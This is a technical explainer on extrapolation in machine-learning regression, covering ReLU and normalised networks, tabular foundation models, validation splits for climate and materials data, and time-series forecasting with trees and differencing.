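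### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A ReLU network is built from units that compute max(0, w·x + b), which is zero on one side of a boundary and linear on the other. With one input and one layer of such units, the output is a chain of straight segments, and each unit adds at most one bend. Training places the bends where they help fit the data. If the last bend is at 1.8 and the network matches x² at 1.8 and at 2, its final segment has slope 3.8 and reaches 11.6 at x = 4. A network that matched the slope of x² at x = 2, which is 4, would give 12.

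Any ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it must become linear eventually. In the main early result on how soon this happens, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, analysed networks in the "neural tangent kernel regime". The neural tangent kernel measures how similarly the network's outputs at two inputs respond to small changes in its parameters θ:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

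Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. A small step of gradient descent changes the prediction at x by a sum of the current errors at the training points, weighted by the kernel values Θ(x, xᵢ). In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training. It stays fixed if the layers are infinitely wide, the initial parameters are random with a suitable scale, and the steps are infinitesimal. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression with Θ. Unlike the squared-exponential kernel, this kernel grows with the size of the inputs, so predictions do not decay to zero.

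The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with squared error in this regime. Take any direction v from the origin, and consider the slope of the prediction between the points tv and (t + h)v:

(f(tv + hv) − f(tv)) / h

As the distance t grows, this slope approaches a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the slope and that constant shrinks at rate O(1/t), so going ten times further out makes it roughly ten times smaller.

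Xu and colleagues also trained finite networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They fitted straight lines to the predictions along rays outside the training region, and the R², the share of variation that a fit explains, was always above 0.99. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. They did well on linear targets and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

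Even when the target is linear, the network's extrapolation depends on which inputs the training data cover. Xu and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the network recovers a linear function everywhere, as the sample grows, if the support contains a connected set that every ray from the origin passes through. A cube around the origin meets this condition, but the interval [0, 2] contains no negative inputs, so the theorem would give no guarantee in the toy problem even if the target were y = 2x. Ordinary linear regression would need only two exact points to recover that line. In experiments, errors became much larger when Xu and colleagues held one input constant or restricted inputs to one sign.

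Guo, He and Morel (2026) point out in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that the regime's equivalence with a fixed kernel does not hold at finite width, where the kernel adapts to the data during training. The evidence that practical networks behave linearly outside the training range therefore comes from measurements and the geometry of ReLU units as well as from the theorem.

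*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which a ReLU network extrapolates correctly. The true function must consist of linear pieces, and the training data must include every bend. A network trained on an interval around zero extrapolates |x| with almost no error, because both pieces appear in the data. A sawtooth with fifty teeth also consists of linear pieces, but training data that covers only three teeth leaves out the bends in the other forty-seven.

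More training data inside the range does little to improve predictions outside it. In one experiment, a fixed network of 12 units was fitted to x² on [−3, 3]. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends in the fitted function rose only from 10 to 12, so the improvement came mostly from better placement of the bends. The outermost pieces were still straight lines, which cannot follow the curve of x² beyond the range.

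### Other activations and layer normalisation

A unit's activation is the function it applies to its weighted inputs. The tanh activation levels off at −1 and 1, so far from the data, each tanh unit that depends on the input is close to one of these values. The network's output therefore approaches a constant, which is a sum of the output weights with plus or minus signs. This constant need not be close to the training outputs at the edge of the range.

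Rocha and colleagues fitted x² on [−3, 3], where the largest output is 9, using a network with sigmoid units (the sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh). Outside that range, the network's output kept rising because some units had not yet reached their limits, then levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

They also tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers. A GELU network usually grows on both sides, even though a single GELU unit approaches zero in one direction and a straight line in the other. This is because fitting x² generally takes units facing in both directions, and each group dominates on one side. Their network ended with slopes of about 5.5 on the right and −5.9 on the left. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, but the correct value was 40,000. Of 15 networks with different widths and random starts, 14 grew on both sides.

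A network can extrapolate well when its activation function resembles the target function. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network with the activation x² extrapolated quadratic targets, but a four-layer one did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Layer normalisation has a larger effect on predictions outside the training range. It shifts and rescales the values within a layer so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. When a very large input doubles, the values entering the layer roughly double, and the rescaling cancels the increase.

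*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) extends the earlier theory to deeper networks in the neural tangent kernel regime. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. Adding it to even one layer keeps the average prediction over random starting parameters within a finite bound at every input, for any training set that meets a mild technical condition. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, because other parameter settings minimise the training error equally well and still give arbitrarily large outputs.

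In experiments with sine, linear and quadratic targets, plain ReLU networks continued in straight lines outside the training range, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. Another test was to predict a measure of structural difference for proteins larger than those in the training set. The R² was 0.50 with layer normalisation, 0.31 without it and 0.27 for boosted trees, although all the models scored between 0.58 and 0.61 on smaller proteins.

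Bounded predictions helped there because the plain network sometimes produced extreme values. For a target that grows without bound, such as x², a bounded prediction must eventually be too low. Ziomek and colleagues make the same point about linear trends and do not claim that layer normalisation solves extrapolation.

### High-dimensional inputs and the best constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported that predictions for images and text instead drifted towards a single constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the "optimal constant solution", the best prediction one can make from the training outputs without seeing the input. Under squared error, that is the average training output, which is 4/3 in the toy problem.

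They trained convolutional networks and transformers on eight data sets, two of them with continuous outputs. The test data included noisy images, sketches of objects that appeared as photographs in the training set, and product reviews from a different source. To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant. The pattern held for classification, squared-error and Gaussian losses. With the Gaussian loss, the network predicts both a mean and a variance, and the variance rose with the shift, so the outputs were not simply shrinking.

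Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's intermediate values, or features. Each layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds constants called bias terms. After training, the weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs mostly lie along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions, so the multiplication shrinks them, and the effect builds up over later layers. The output then comes mainly from the bias terms. When the researchers replaced the features near the end of a network with zeros, the output was close to the optimal constant.

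They measured this mechanism in image classifiers and in networks trained with squared error. Their theorems cover only two-class classification with an exponential loss in simplified ReLU networks, so the theorems do not prove that a regression network returns to the average training output. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

A predictable default can be useful. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible answer to a question about an image, with 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best constant prediction gave declining the highest reward, and the system declined more often as the images became noisier.

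### Reconciling straight lines with constants

In the toy problem, a straight-line continuation gives about 12 and a return to the best constant gives 1.3. The two findings concern different shifts, inputs and architectures, so they conflict less than it appears from these numbers.

Xu's theorem describes inputs that grow larger along a fixed direction. Adding noise to an image or replacing a photograph with a sketch mostly changes the pattern of pixels, while their values stay within the same limits. The theorems from Kang and colleagues also restrict inputs to a ball of radius 1. Most of their analysis covers ReLU networks without bias terms, where doubling the input doubles the output. Such a network can therefore produce a smaller output for an unfamiliar pattern, and that output will still grow linearly as the pattern is scaled up.

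Ziomek and colleagues note that when a ReLU network has very many input features, its neural tangent kernel is almost constant until the inputs become quite large. Most pairs of training examples are also nearly at right angles, so the paper's condition for guaranteeing unlimited growth rarely holds. Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim of unlimited growth to regression networks without normalisation or bounded outputs, because normalisation layers limit the features and a classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1.

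Outside the training range, a plain ReLU network with a few numerical inputs is more likely to continue in a straight line, while a deep image or text model is more likely to drift towards a constant. For networks between these cases, there is no theorem that determines which pattern a given one will follow. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs or how far it goes. Neither pattern reproduces a curved target. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an extreme one.

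### Pretrained tabular models

Tabular foundation models learn a general prediction method in pretraining, before they are applied to the user's data. According to the technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026), they have overtaken boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables. Their predictions outside the range of the user's data depend largely on the examples used in pretraining.

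*TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how version 2 of the best-known model works. Its developers generated about 130 million synthetic data sets from random causal models, in which some variables determine others through small neural networks or decision trees. They split each data set into training and test rows and trained a transformer to predict the test outputs from the training rows. A user supplies a whole training table along with the new inputs, and the model returns predictions without changing its parameters. For regression, version 2 gives a probability for each of a series of output intervals instead of a single number (*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, 2026).

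*From Tables to Time* (2025) points out that the random split draws both halves of each synthetic data set from the same distribution, so the test outputs usually lie within the range of the training outputs. Pretraining therefore rewards interpolation and does little to teach the model to continue a trend. This fits the sine and power-law experiments of Aguilar and colleagues, in which TabPFN failed outside the training range on raw inputs.

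Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, tested versions 2 and 2.5 on exact calculations. They turned 100 school-level word problems into programs, such as one that computes a final price from a base price, a discount and a tax rate, and generated a noise-free table from each. In the main test, each method received the 102 rows with the smallest outputs out of 128 sampled rows and predicted the outputs of the other 26. About 96% of the test outputs were higher than every training output.

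Most test rows (82%) had every input within its training range. Predicting them is still extrapolation in the sense used here, because removing the largest outputs removes a region of input combinations from the training distribution. For example, if the output is price times quantity, the training set may contain high prices and large quantities but no row with both.

Version 2.5 followed the trend fairly well. Its median R² across the problems was 0.76, compared with 0.999 when the training and test rows were split at random. Version 2 had a median of −1.34, slightly better than the −1.67 from always predicting the largest training output. (A negative R² means the errors are larger than those from predicting the average test output.) Forests and boosted trees scored between −3.35 and −5.22. Version 2.5 can therefore predict well beyond the largest training output, which trees generally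 cannot.

However, only 7.8% of its predictions rounded to the correct whole number when extrapolating, compared with 39.5% on the random split. Increasing the sample from 128 rows to 2,048 raised the random-split figure by 22.5 percentage points but the extrapolation figure by only 0.4.

The next table gives the percentage of exact answers for each type of calculation. The number of problems of each type is in brackets.

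| Method | Linear (14) | Multiplicative (11) | Quadratic (19) | Rational (7) | Other (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Linear regression on logarithms | 28.3 | 100 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| Degree-2 polynomial | 100 | 9.1 | 100 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Symbolic regression | 100 | 100 | 82.0 | 100 | 58.2 |
| TabPFN 2.5 | 33.5 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
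| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.0 | 81.8 | 52.5 | 14.3 | 26.7 |

The simple regressions score 100 partly because Cheng and colleagues assigned each problem to the simplest formula type that reproduced its full table. The low scores are more informative. Linear regression answered every linear problem but no quadratic one, as the toy problem would suggest. Symbolic regression did best because it searches over many formulas made from basic arithmetic operations, and most of these problems have such a formula. On 13 competition-level problems, no method answered more than about 18% of the extrapolation questions exactly.

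These results apply to noise-free calculations and to TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5. Zhang and colleagues list two later releases, TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, which may continue trends differently.

### Language models doing regression

A language model can also do regression "in context" by reading the training rows as text and writing its predictions for the new ones. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. It answered 39.2% of the extrapolation questions exactly, compared with 8.9% for TabPFN 2.5. The two models' scores were close on the random split.

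In this comparison, the prompt also included the column names and an identifier showing which public collection of word problems the table came from, so the language model could have used knowledge of similar problems as well as the numbers. Stronger language models have appeared since, and 39.2% is not an upper limit for the approach.

The model usually answered either all of a problem's extrapolation questions correctly (32 problems) or none of them (49 problems). In those 49, its median R² was −11.1, so its squared errors were typically about twelve times those from predicting the average test output.

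## How large are the errors on real data?

To measure a model's error outside the training range, researchers need outputs from there, which they usually don't have. They therefore hold out part of an existing data set, fit a model to the rest and test it on the held-out part. In the toy problem, they might fit a model to inputs between 0 and 1.5 and test it on inputs between 1.5 and 2.

Such a test measures the error only as far out as the hidden data reach. Suppose a model fitted to x² continues along the tangent beyond the edge of its training data, as ReLU networks roughly do. If the training data end at 1.5, its error at x = 2 is 0.25. If they end at 2, its error at x = 4 is 4. The second point is four times as far from the edge, so its error is sixteen times as large.

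### What to hide

| Hidden cases | What the test measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | error on new cases like the training cases | almost no hidden case is outside the support |
| One end of an input's range | error just past the edge | no information about larger distances |
| A cluster of similar inputs | error on an unfamiliar kind of case | the cluster may lie between others |
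| A climate, season or chemical family | error under a change that matters in practice | the hidden group may look familiar in the model's features |
| The highest or lowest outputs | ability to predict values beyond those in training | the inputs may be ordinary, and noise biases the training data |

Random splits are the usual choice, and they hide extrapolation errors. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018) show why using data on superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. Such data sets contain many variants of a few parent compounds, so a model can predict the value for one variant from similar ones in the training set. With a random split, their model correctly predicted a high critical temperature for the compound YBCO. When they left all the cuprates, the family that includes YBCO, out of the training set, the model predicted a below-average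 critical temperature for it.

Their alternative is leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation. They rescale the inputs and run k-means, which sorts points into k groups around k centres. They then hold out each group once, and repeat the procedure for every k from 2 to 10.

A hidden cluster can be in the middle of the data instead of at the edge. If k-means cut the toy inputs into five intervals, only two would be at the ends. If the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 were hidden, a straight line across the gap would have an error of at most 0.04. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (2026) avoids hiding a middle cluster by choosing the one whose centre is farthest from the average of all the data. Cluster sizes can also differ widely, which affects the scores. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022), in *Random projections and Kernelised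 Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation*, recommend applying a kernel function before clustering.

Another way to build a test set is to choose isolated cases. One test set in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) consists of the 500 materials in the sparsest parts of a two-dimensional map of the inputs. Testing on these materials is closer to weak extrapolation.

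### Extreme inputs and extreme outputs

Some studies hide cases by their outputs instead of their inputs, as in the TabularMath test that removed the rows with the largest results. In the toy problem, the two approaches are equivalent, since hiding outputs above 2.25 is the same as hiding inputs above 1.5. They would differ if the inputs ran from −2 to 2, because hiding outputs below 1 would then remove the middle of the input range and leave both ends.

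With noisy data, selecting by output also biases the remaining training data. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.2 and the modeller holds out every case with an output above 2.25. At x = 1.5, where the true value is 2.25, only cases with negative noise stay in the training set, and their outputs average about 0.16 too low. The training and test data therefore differ by more than a covariate shift.

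Selecting test cases by output is still useful in practice, because people often search for cases better than any on record. In *Accuracy Prediction for NAS Acceleration using Feature Selection and Extrapolation*, Hakim (2022) sorted 440 neural-network designs by accuracy. Hakim trained models on the lower half and tested them on the upper half, did the reverse, and also trained on the middle and tested on both ends. Tree-based methods had been among the best on the ordinary split, but they cannot predict outside the range of the training outputs, so Hakim added linear regressions on transformed outputs.

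*Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) reports a much better result for a neural network. The target was formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability relative to its elements, and the training values ranged from −1.7 to 0.1 eV per atom. Predictions from a standard graph network, CGCNN, clustered near that range. A model that learned its representation of the materials in a separate step made predictions far outside it, with a root-mean-square error of 0.205 eV per atom and an R² of 0.975. These figures imply that the test outputs had a standard deviation of about 1.3 eV per atom. A spread that wide makes a high R² easier to reach, so the error in eV is more informative.

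### Warmer climates

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are too large to show individual clouds, so a regression model can be used to predict how fast small-scale processes heat and moisten the air, given the temperature and humidity at each height. Simulations can supply the correct outputs for a warmer climate, which lets researchers train the regression model on one climate and test it on another.

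In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) tested networks in a simulated climate with the sea surface 4 °C warmer than in training. For a network with raw temperature and humidity as inputs, the average R² fell from 0.72 to 0.26. In the warm tropics, R² was negative for the rate at which moisture turns into precipitation. Another network used inputs that Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) designed in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* to change little between climates. Its R² fell less, from 0.72 to 0.46. Liu and O'Gorman's own method, also called CERA, reached 0.53 in the warm climate, but it needs unlabelled inputs from that climate during training.

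Extrapolation may not be the only reason for such a drop, because a warmer climate can be harder to predict even for a model trained on it. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, separate the two effects with a ratio:

relative error = (error in the test group after training on another group) / (error in the test group after training on that same group)

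One study used seasons as a stand-in for climate change, training seven network designs on each season in turn and testing them on the other three. With four regions and three random starts, this gave 336 models and 1,008 tests. The relative error, where 1 means that the shift did no harm, generally rose with the distance between the input distributions. But in some cases it was below 1, which means that another season provided better training data than the test season itself.

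To test whether a seasonal shift can stand in for a long-term one, researchers trained up to 200 small networks per region to predict monthly rainfall from observation-based records. Networks that performed better under the shift from the cool season to the warm one also tended to perform better under the shift from 1979–1988 to 2019–2025. The relationship was statistically significant in three of four regions.

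These tests do not show how much of the error comes from inputs outside the training support. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues measured shifts by energy distance, which is twice the average distance between a training input and a test input, minus the average distance between two training inputs and the average distance between two test inputs. Energy distance can be positive even when every test input is inside the support. For example, it is 1/3 if the training inputs are uniform on [0, 2] and the test inputs are uniform on [1, 2].

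Beucler and colleagues' results let us calculate the same ratio for a much larger shift. They simulated an ocean-covered planet with the sea surface either 4 °C colder or 4 °C warmer than a reference climate. The table gives mean squared errors (in W²/m⁴) for models trained in the cold climate and, for comparison, for the same models trained in the warm climate.

| Model | Cold climate | Warm climate | Warm climate, trained there | Relative error |
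|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 643 | 1.2 |
| Neural network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 362 | 6.0 |
| Neural network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 355 | 1.2 |

The network with raw inputs beat linear regression in the cold climate but had almost three times its error in the warm one. Linear regression's error also more than doubled, mostly because the warm climate was harder to predict. The network with transformed inputs lost little accuracy to the shift and was the most accurate of the three in both climates.

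The main transformation replaces specific humidity, the amount of water vapour in the air, with relative humidity. Warm air can hold more vapour, so specific humidity in the warm climate goes far beyond its training range. Relative humidity is the amount of vapour divided by the maximum the air can hold, so it stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate. The change therefore turns much of the extrapolation into interpolation. Beucler and colleagues chose the transformations by comparing results in the reference climate, so the choice used some outputs from a climate warmer than the training one.

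A technique that reduces error under one shift may increase it under another. Dropout and batch normalisation, two standard techniques that help networks generalise, raised the raw-input network's error from 2,167 to 3,225 in the warm climate. In the test on a planet with continents, they reduced it from 1,098 to 258, close to linear regression's 242.

The size of the error also depends on the direction of the shift. O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, trained a random forest to imitate an existing formula for convection, the rising of warm, moist air. The formula was the same in every climate, so only the inputs changed. In the control climate, the forest's R² was 0.82 on new cases. In a climate 6.5 °C warmer, it had no skill within about 25° of the equator, where temperatures were higher than any in its training data.

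A forest trained on the warm climate did well in the control climate nearly everywhere except near the poles, where convection has little effect. O'Gorman and Dwyer attributed its success to the warm climate's middle and high latitudes, which resemble the control climate's tropics. To check, they trained a forest only on warm-climate data from beyond 25° latitude. It predicted the control climate's tropics well but failed in the warm climate's tropics. The forest could therefore predict a new climate as long as its training data contained similar columns of air, even from a different latitude.

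### New families of materials

Meredig and colleagues compared random splits with leave-one-cluster-out tests for three kinds of model. The table shows the median correlation between predicted and actual values, first for random splits and then for held-out clusters.

| Data set | Random forest | Nearest neighbour | Linear (ridge) regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors, critical temperature | 0.87 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.76 → 0.30 |
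| Thermoelectrics, efficiency measure | 0.52 → 0.23 | 0.45 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.10 |
| Steel, fatigue strength | 0.99 → 0.24 | 0.96 → 0.05 | 0.98 → −0.41 |

On the steel data, all three models scored almost perfectly on random splits but poorly on clusters held out of training. The cluster scores depended heavily on the number of clusters, with a standard deviation of 0.37 for the random forest on steel. On the superconductor data, the random forest did worse than copying the value of the nearest training case.

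Results were very different on larger databases. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests, each of which left a chemical or structural group out of the training data, such as every compound containing a given element. On one database of about 146,000 materials, ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms, predicted formation energy with an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements. Boosted trees reached that level for 68%, even though trees cannot continue a trend.

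These scores are high because most of the tests require little extrapolation in the features the models use. The models represent each element by properties such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table. Magnesium has neighbours with similar properties, so compounds without magnesium still cover most of the region of feature space where magnesium compounds lie. A language model that read element names as separate text tokens was not given these similarities, and it did worst on most of the hidden elements.

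To check this, Li and colleagues mapped the features in two dimensions and estimated the density of training data around each test compound. When they left magnesium compounds out of training, 76% of the test compounds were in well-covered regions. The share was 92% when they left out all materials with five or more elements, a test that earlier work had presented as evidence of an emergent ability to generalise. When they left out oxygen compounds, only 13% of the test compounds were in well-covered regions. The R² was above 0.9 for some of these compounds and close to 0 for the other 87%.

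Two-dimensional maps distort distances, and a low-density region may still be inside the support. Density predicted the error only on average. The maps are therefore better evidence that the easy tests were interpolation than that every compound in the hard tests was outside the support.

In the hard tests, more data often made the predictions worse. Li and colleagues excluded hydrogen compounds from training, using a database of about a million materials. When they increased the training set from 10,000 to 1,000,000 materials, the average error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold, while the error on new compounds without hydrogen kept falling. The model increasingly overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, apparently because it fit the chemistry of the other elements more closely. Such predictions could still help rank candidates. In the database of 146,000 materials, they had a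 correlation with the true values of about 0.7 for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds when those compounds were excluded from training.

Tests that hid one type of crystal symmetry were easier still, with ALIGNN's R² above 0.95 for every hidden space group, the finest symmetry class used. A slight distortion can move a crystal into a different symmetry class, so near-copies of the hidden crystals remain in the training data. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites harder structure-based tests by Omee and colleagues, in which graph networks did much worse than on ordinary splits. The label "out-of-distribution" is therefore a poor guide to a test's difficulty unless its designers also report how close the hidden cases are to the training data.

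A model can also score well by using a shortcut. *Clever Materials* (2026) shows that chemical descriptors can reveal details of the publication that reported a material. In some of the paper's five tasks, these details alone predicted the property almost as well as a conventional model, but they did not help predict battery capacity. Ordinary validation does not reliably detect such shortcuts, and the paper recommends also splitting the data by group and by date.

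### Switching to a simpler model

In the climate results, linear regression was less accurate than a neural network inside the training range and more accurate outside it. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, looked for the same pattern in nine data sets, ranging from melting temperatures to fish weights. They compared linear regressions on a single constructed feature with random forests and neural networks that used all the original inputs. They divided the root-mean-square error by the standard deviation of the test outputs, so always predicting the test average would score 1.

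On random splits, the median error was 0.67 for the linear models and 0.33 for the complex models. On hidden clusters, it was 0.81 for the linear models and 0.77 for the complex ones. The complex models lost most of their advantage but still predicted better in 60% of the comparisons, and neither kind predicted well. The linear models also benefited from a separate validation cluster that the complex models did not use. For each split, Muckley and colleagues generated 500,000 candidate features and kept the one that correlated best with that cluster's outputs.

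In *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data*, Hsieh (2020) asked whether a linear prediction should replace a nonlinear one only where the input is unusual. The nonlinear model averaged the predictions of 100 small neural networks. The six data sets covered the flow of two Canadian rivers, sediment in a third, rainfall in Vancouver, wind speed in Jersey and fine-particle pollution in Beijing. Hsieh trained on one part of each record and tested on the rest, then reversed the order.

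Hsieh identified outliers using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the training average, relative to the spread and correlations of the training inputs. A test input counted as an outlier if this distance exceeded that of 99% of the training inputs and it lay farther from the average than its nearest training point. These outliers include some cases of weak extrapolation. The nonlinear model generally had a lower error than linear regression on ordinary inputs, but it was often worse on outliers, where some runs had very large errors.

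Hsieh's replacement keeps the nonlinear model for ordinary inputs and extends it in a straight line to outliers. It estimates the slope along the lines to the nearest training point and to the centre of the data, using two step sizes for each. The final prediction is the median of the four resulting extrapolations and the original nonlinear prediction. On outliers, this method tended to have a lower error than the nonlinear model and, by a smaller margin, than ordinary linear regression, but its rank correlation was no better than linear regression's.

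The benefit depended on how far the outliers were from the training data. Hsieh rescaled each input so that its training values ran from −1 to 1, then took the largest absolute value in the test data. On this scale, x = 4 in the toy problem becomes 3, and Hsieh calls outliers above 3 extreme. The wind data reached only about 1.25, and the nonlinear model did well even on the outliers in that data.

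The Beijing data reached 7.73 when Hsieh trained on the later years. During a storm in July 2012, accumulated rainfall rose to 223 mm, compared with a training maximum of 51.1 mm. The rain cleared the air, but some runs of the nonlinear model predicted high pollution. Most runs gave negative concentrations, as did linear regression and the straight-line extension. Hsieh set negative values to zero, which brought them close to the low level observed. The linear methods correctly predicted a fall in pollution but needed this correction to be accurate.

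At the Stave River, the snowpack held 231 mm of water, compared with at most 64 mm in the training data. The nonlinear model greatly overestimated the river's flow, and linear regression underestimated it. The effect of deep snow depends on the temperature, because flow is low in cold weather and high during a thaw. Linear regression could not represent this interaction. The straight-line extension performed well because it started from a nonlinear model that had learned the interaction.

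Hsieh notes that linear extrapolation is not guaranteed to do better on any particular data set. For strong outliers, Hsieh recommends using one of the linear predictions or warning that no reliable prediction is possible.

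## How does time-series forecasting differ from extrapolation in regression?

Forecasts are for dates later than any in the training data, so a model that takes the date as an input always extrapolates. Most forecasting models avoid this by taking recent values of the series as inputs instead. For example, a model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from the last three days' temperatures has probably been trained on similar three-day sequences.

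A model that predicts a series from its own past values is an autoregression. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a textbook chapter, gives the linear version:

y_t = c + φ₁y_{t−1} + … + φ_p y_{t−p} + ε_t

Here c and the φs are coefficients and ε_t is noise. This is an ordinary regression in which each training case has p consecutive values as inputs and the next value as its output. A tree or a network can replace the linear formula.

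A series is stationary if a run of consecutive values has the same joint distribution wherever the run starts. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) calls this strong stationarity. Each case in an autoregression is a run of p + 1 values, so if the series is stationary, a future case has the same distribution as the training cases, and its inputs lie inside the support. A short record may still contain few examples of rare values, so weak extrapolation remains possible. Trends, seasonal patterns and sudden changes of level make a series non-stationary.

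### A trend and its differences

Suppose y = 100 + 2t and the record covers t = 1 to 100, so the values run from 102 to 300. A regression tree fitted on t predicts just under 300 at t = 120, where the correct value is 340. Using the previous value as the input instead of t doesn't help, because the tree's predictions are flat beyond its last threshold. It returns just under 300 for the next step and every step after.

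Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous value. Here every change is 2, so a tree fitted to the changes predicts +2 at each step. Adding twenty of these predicted changes to the last observed value, 300, gives a forecast of 340 twenty steps ahead.

Differencing moved the problem back inside the training range by assuming that changes keep their past distribution. Past data cannot confirm that this assumption will hold at later dates. If growth had stopped at t = 100, the forecast of 340 would be 40 too high, and the tree fitted on t would be almost exactly right.

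Differencing once is not enough for the toy problem. If x is time and x² is observed at intervals of 0.1 on [0, 2], the changes between observations grow from 0.01 to 0.39. A tree fitted to these changes adds at most 0.39 per step, so its forecast at x = 4 is at most 11.8. Differencing twice gives the correct answer of 16, because each change is 0.02 larger than the last. This requires the stronger assumption that the changes keep growing by the same amount, which fitting a quadratic also assumes. OTexts advises against differencing more than necessary, because doing so creates patterns that the original series does not have.

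Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, tested trees on 23,000 yearly series from the M4 forecasting competition. In about 76% of them, the values to be forecast went outside the historical range. The trees used the previous five values to forecast six years ahead. The table gives the mean absolute error of the forecasts divided by the average error of repeating the previous value within the historical data.

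| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, original values | 7.90 | 6.58 |
| Tree, differencing | 4.02 | 2.67 |
| Tree, mean of the five inputs subtracted | 3.39 | 2.47 |
| Random forest, mean of the five inputs subtracted | 3.17 | 2.28 |
| Exponential smoothing | 3.44 | 2.33 |
| ARIMA | 3.40 | 2.31 |

Exponential smoothing estimates the current level and trend by giving recent values more weight. ARIMA combines differencing with an autoregression that can also use past forecast errors. Neither classical method had an advantage over a random forest once the forest's inputs and outputs were measured relative to recent values. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that ARIMA copes with non-stationary series only by differencing them, which any machine-learning method can also do.

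### Order, past forecasts and new outcomes

In ordinary regression, held-out data often lies far from the inputs where predictions are needed. Forecasters have less of this problem because their data is ordered in time, so they can hold out the latest observations. A forecaster who needs predictions 20 steps ahead can test how well the model predicts 20 steps ahead on past data.

Rolling-origin evaluation does this repeatedly. The forecaster picks a past date as the origin, fits the model to the data up to that date, forecasts the next few steps, compares the forecasts with the outcomes, and then moves the origin forward. In the trend example, origins from t = 50 to t = 80 give 31 forecasts for 20 steps ahead with known outcomes. The forecast from the tree fitted on t is slightly more than 40 too low every time, so the forecaster can discover the fault before relying on the model.

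A single forecast origin gives only one forecast for each number of steps ahead, and the result may depend on a special period such as Christmas. As the origin moves, the training data can either grow or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest values. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer a growing training set, especially for short series. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that normalising or smoothing the whole series before splitting it leaks future information into the training data.

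In forecasting, new outcomes also keep arriving. A shop learns tomorrow's sales tomorrow evening, and can then use them as inputs for the next forecast or to refit the model. Someone who uses a regression model at x = 4 may never observe the true output there. Errors in long forecasts take longer to correct, since the outcome of a 20-step forecast arrives 20 steps later.

These advantages depend on the past containing changes like the ones to come. Thirty accurate forecasts from a calm period don't measure how the model would behave in a crisis.

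### When forecasting becomes extrapolation

Many forecasts use an external driver, such as price or rainfall. If a shop has never offered a discount above 20%, a sales forecast for a 50% discount is extrapolation, even if past sales were regular. The record snowpack at the Stave River in Hsieh's study is another example.

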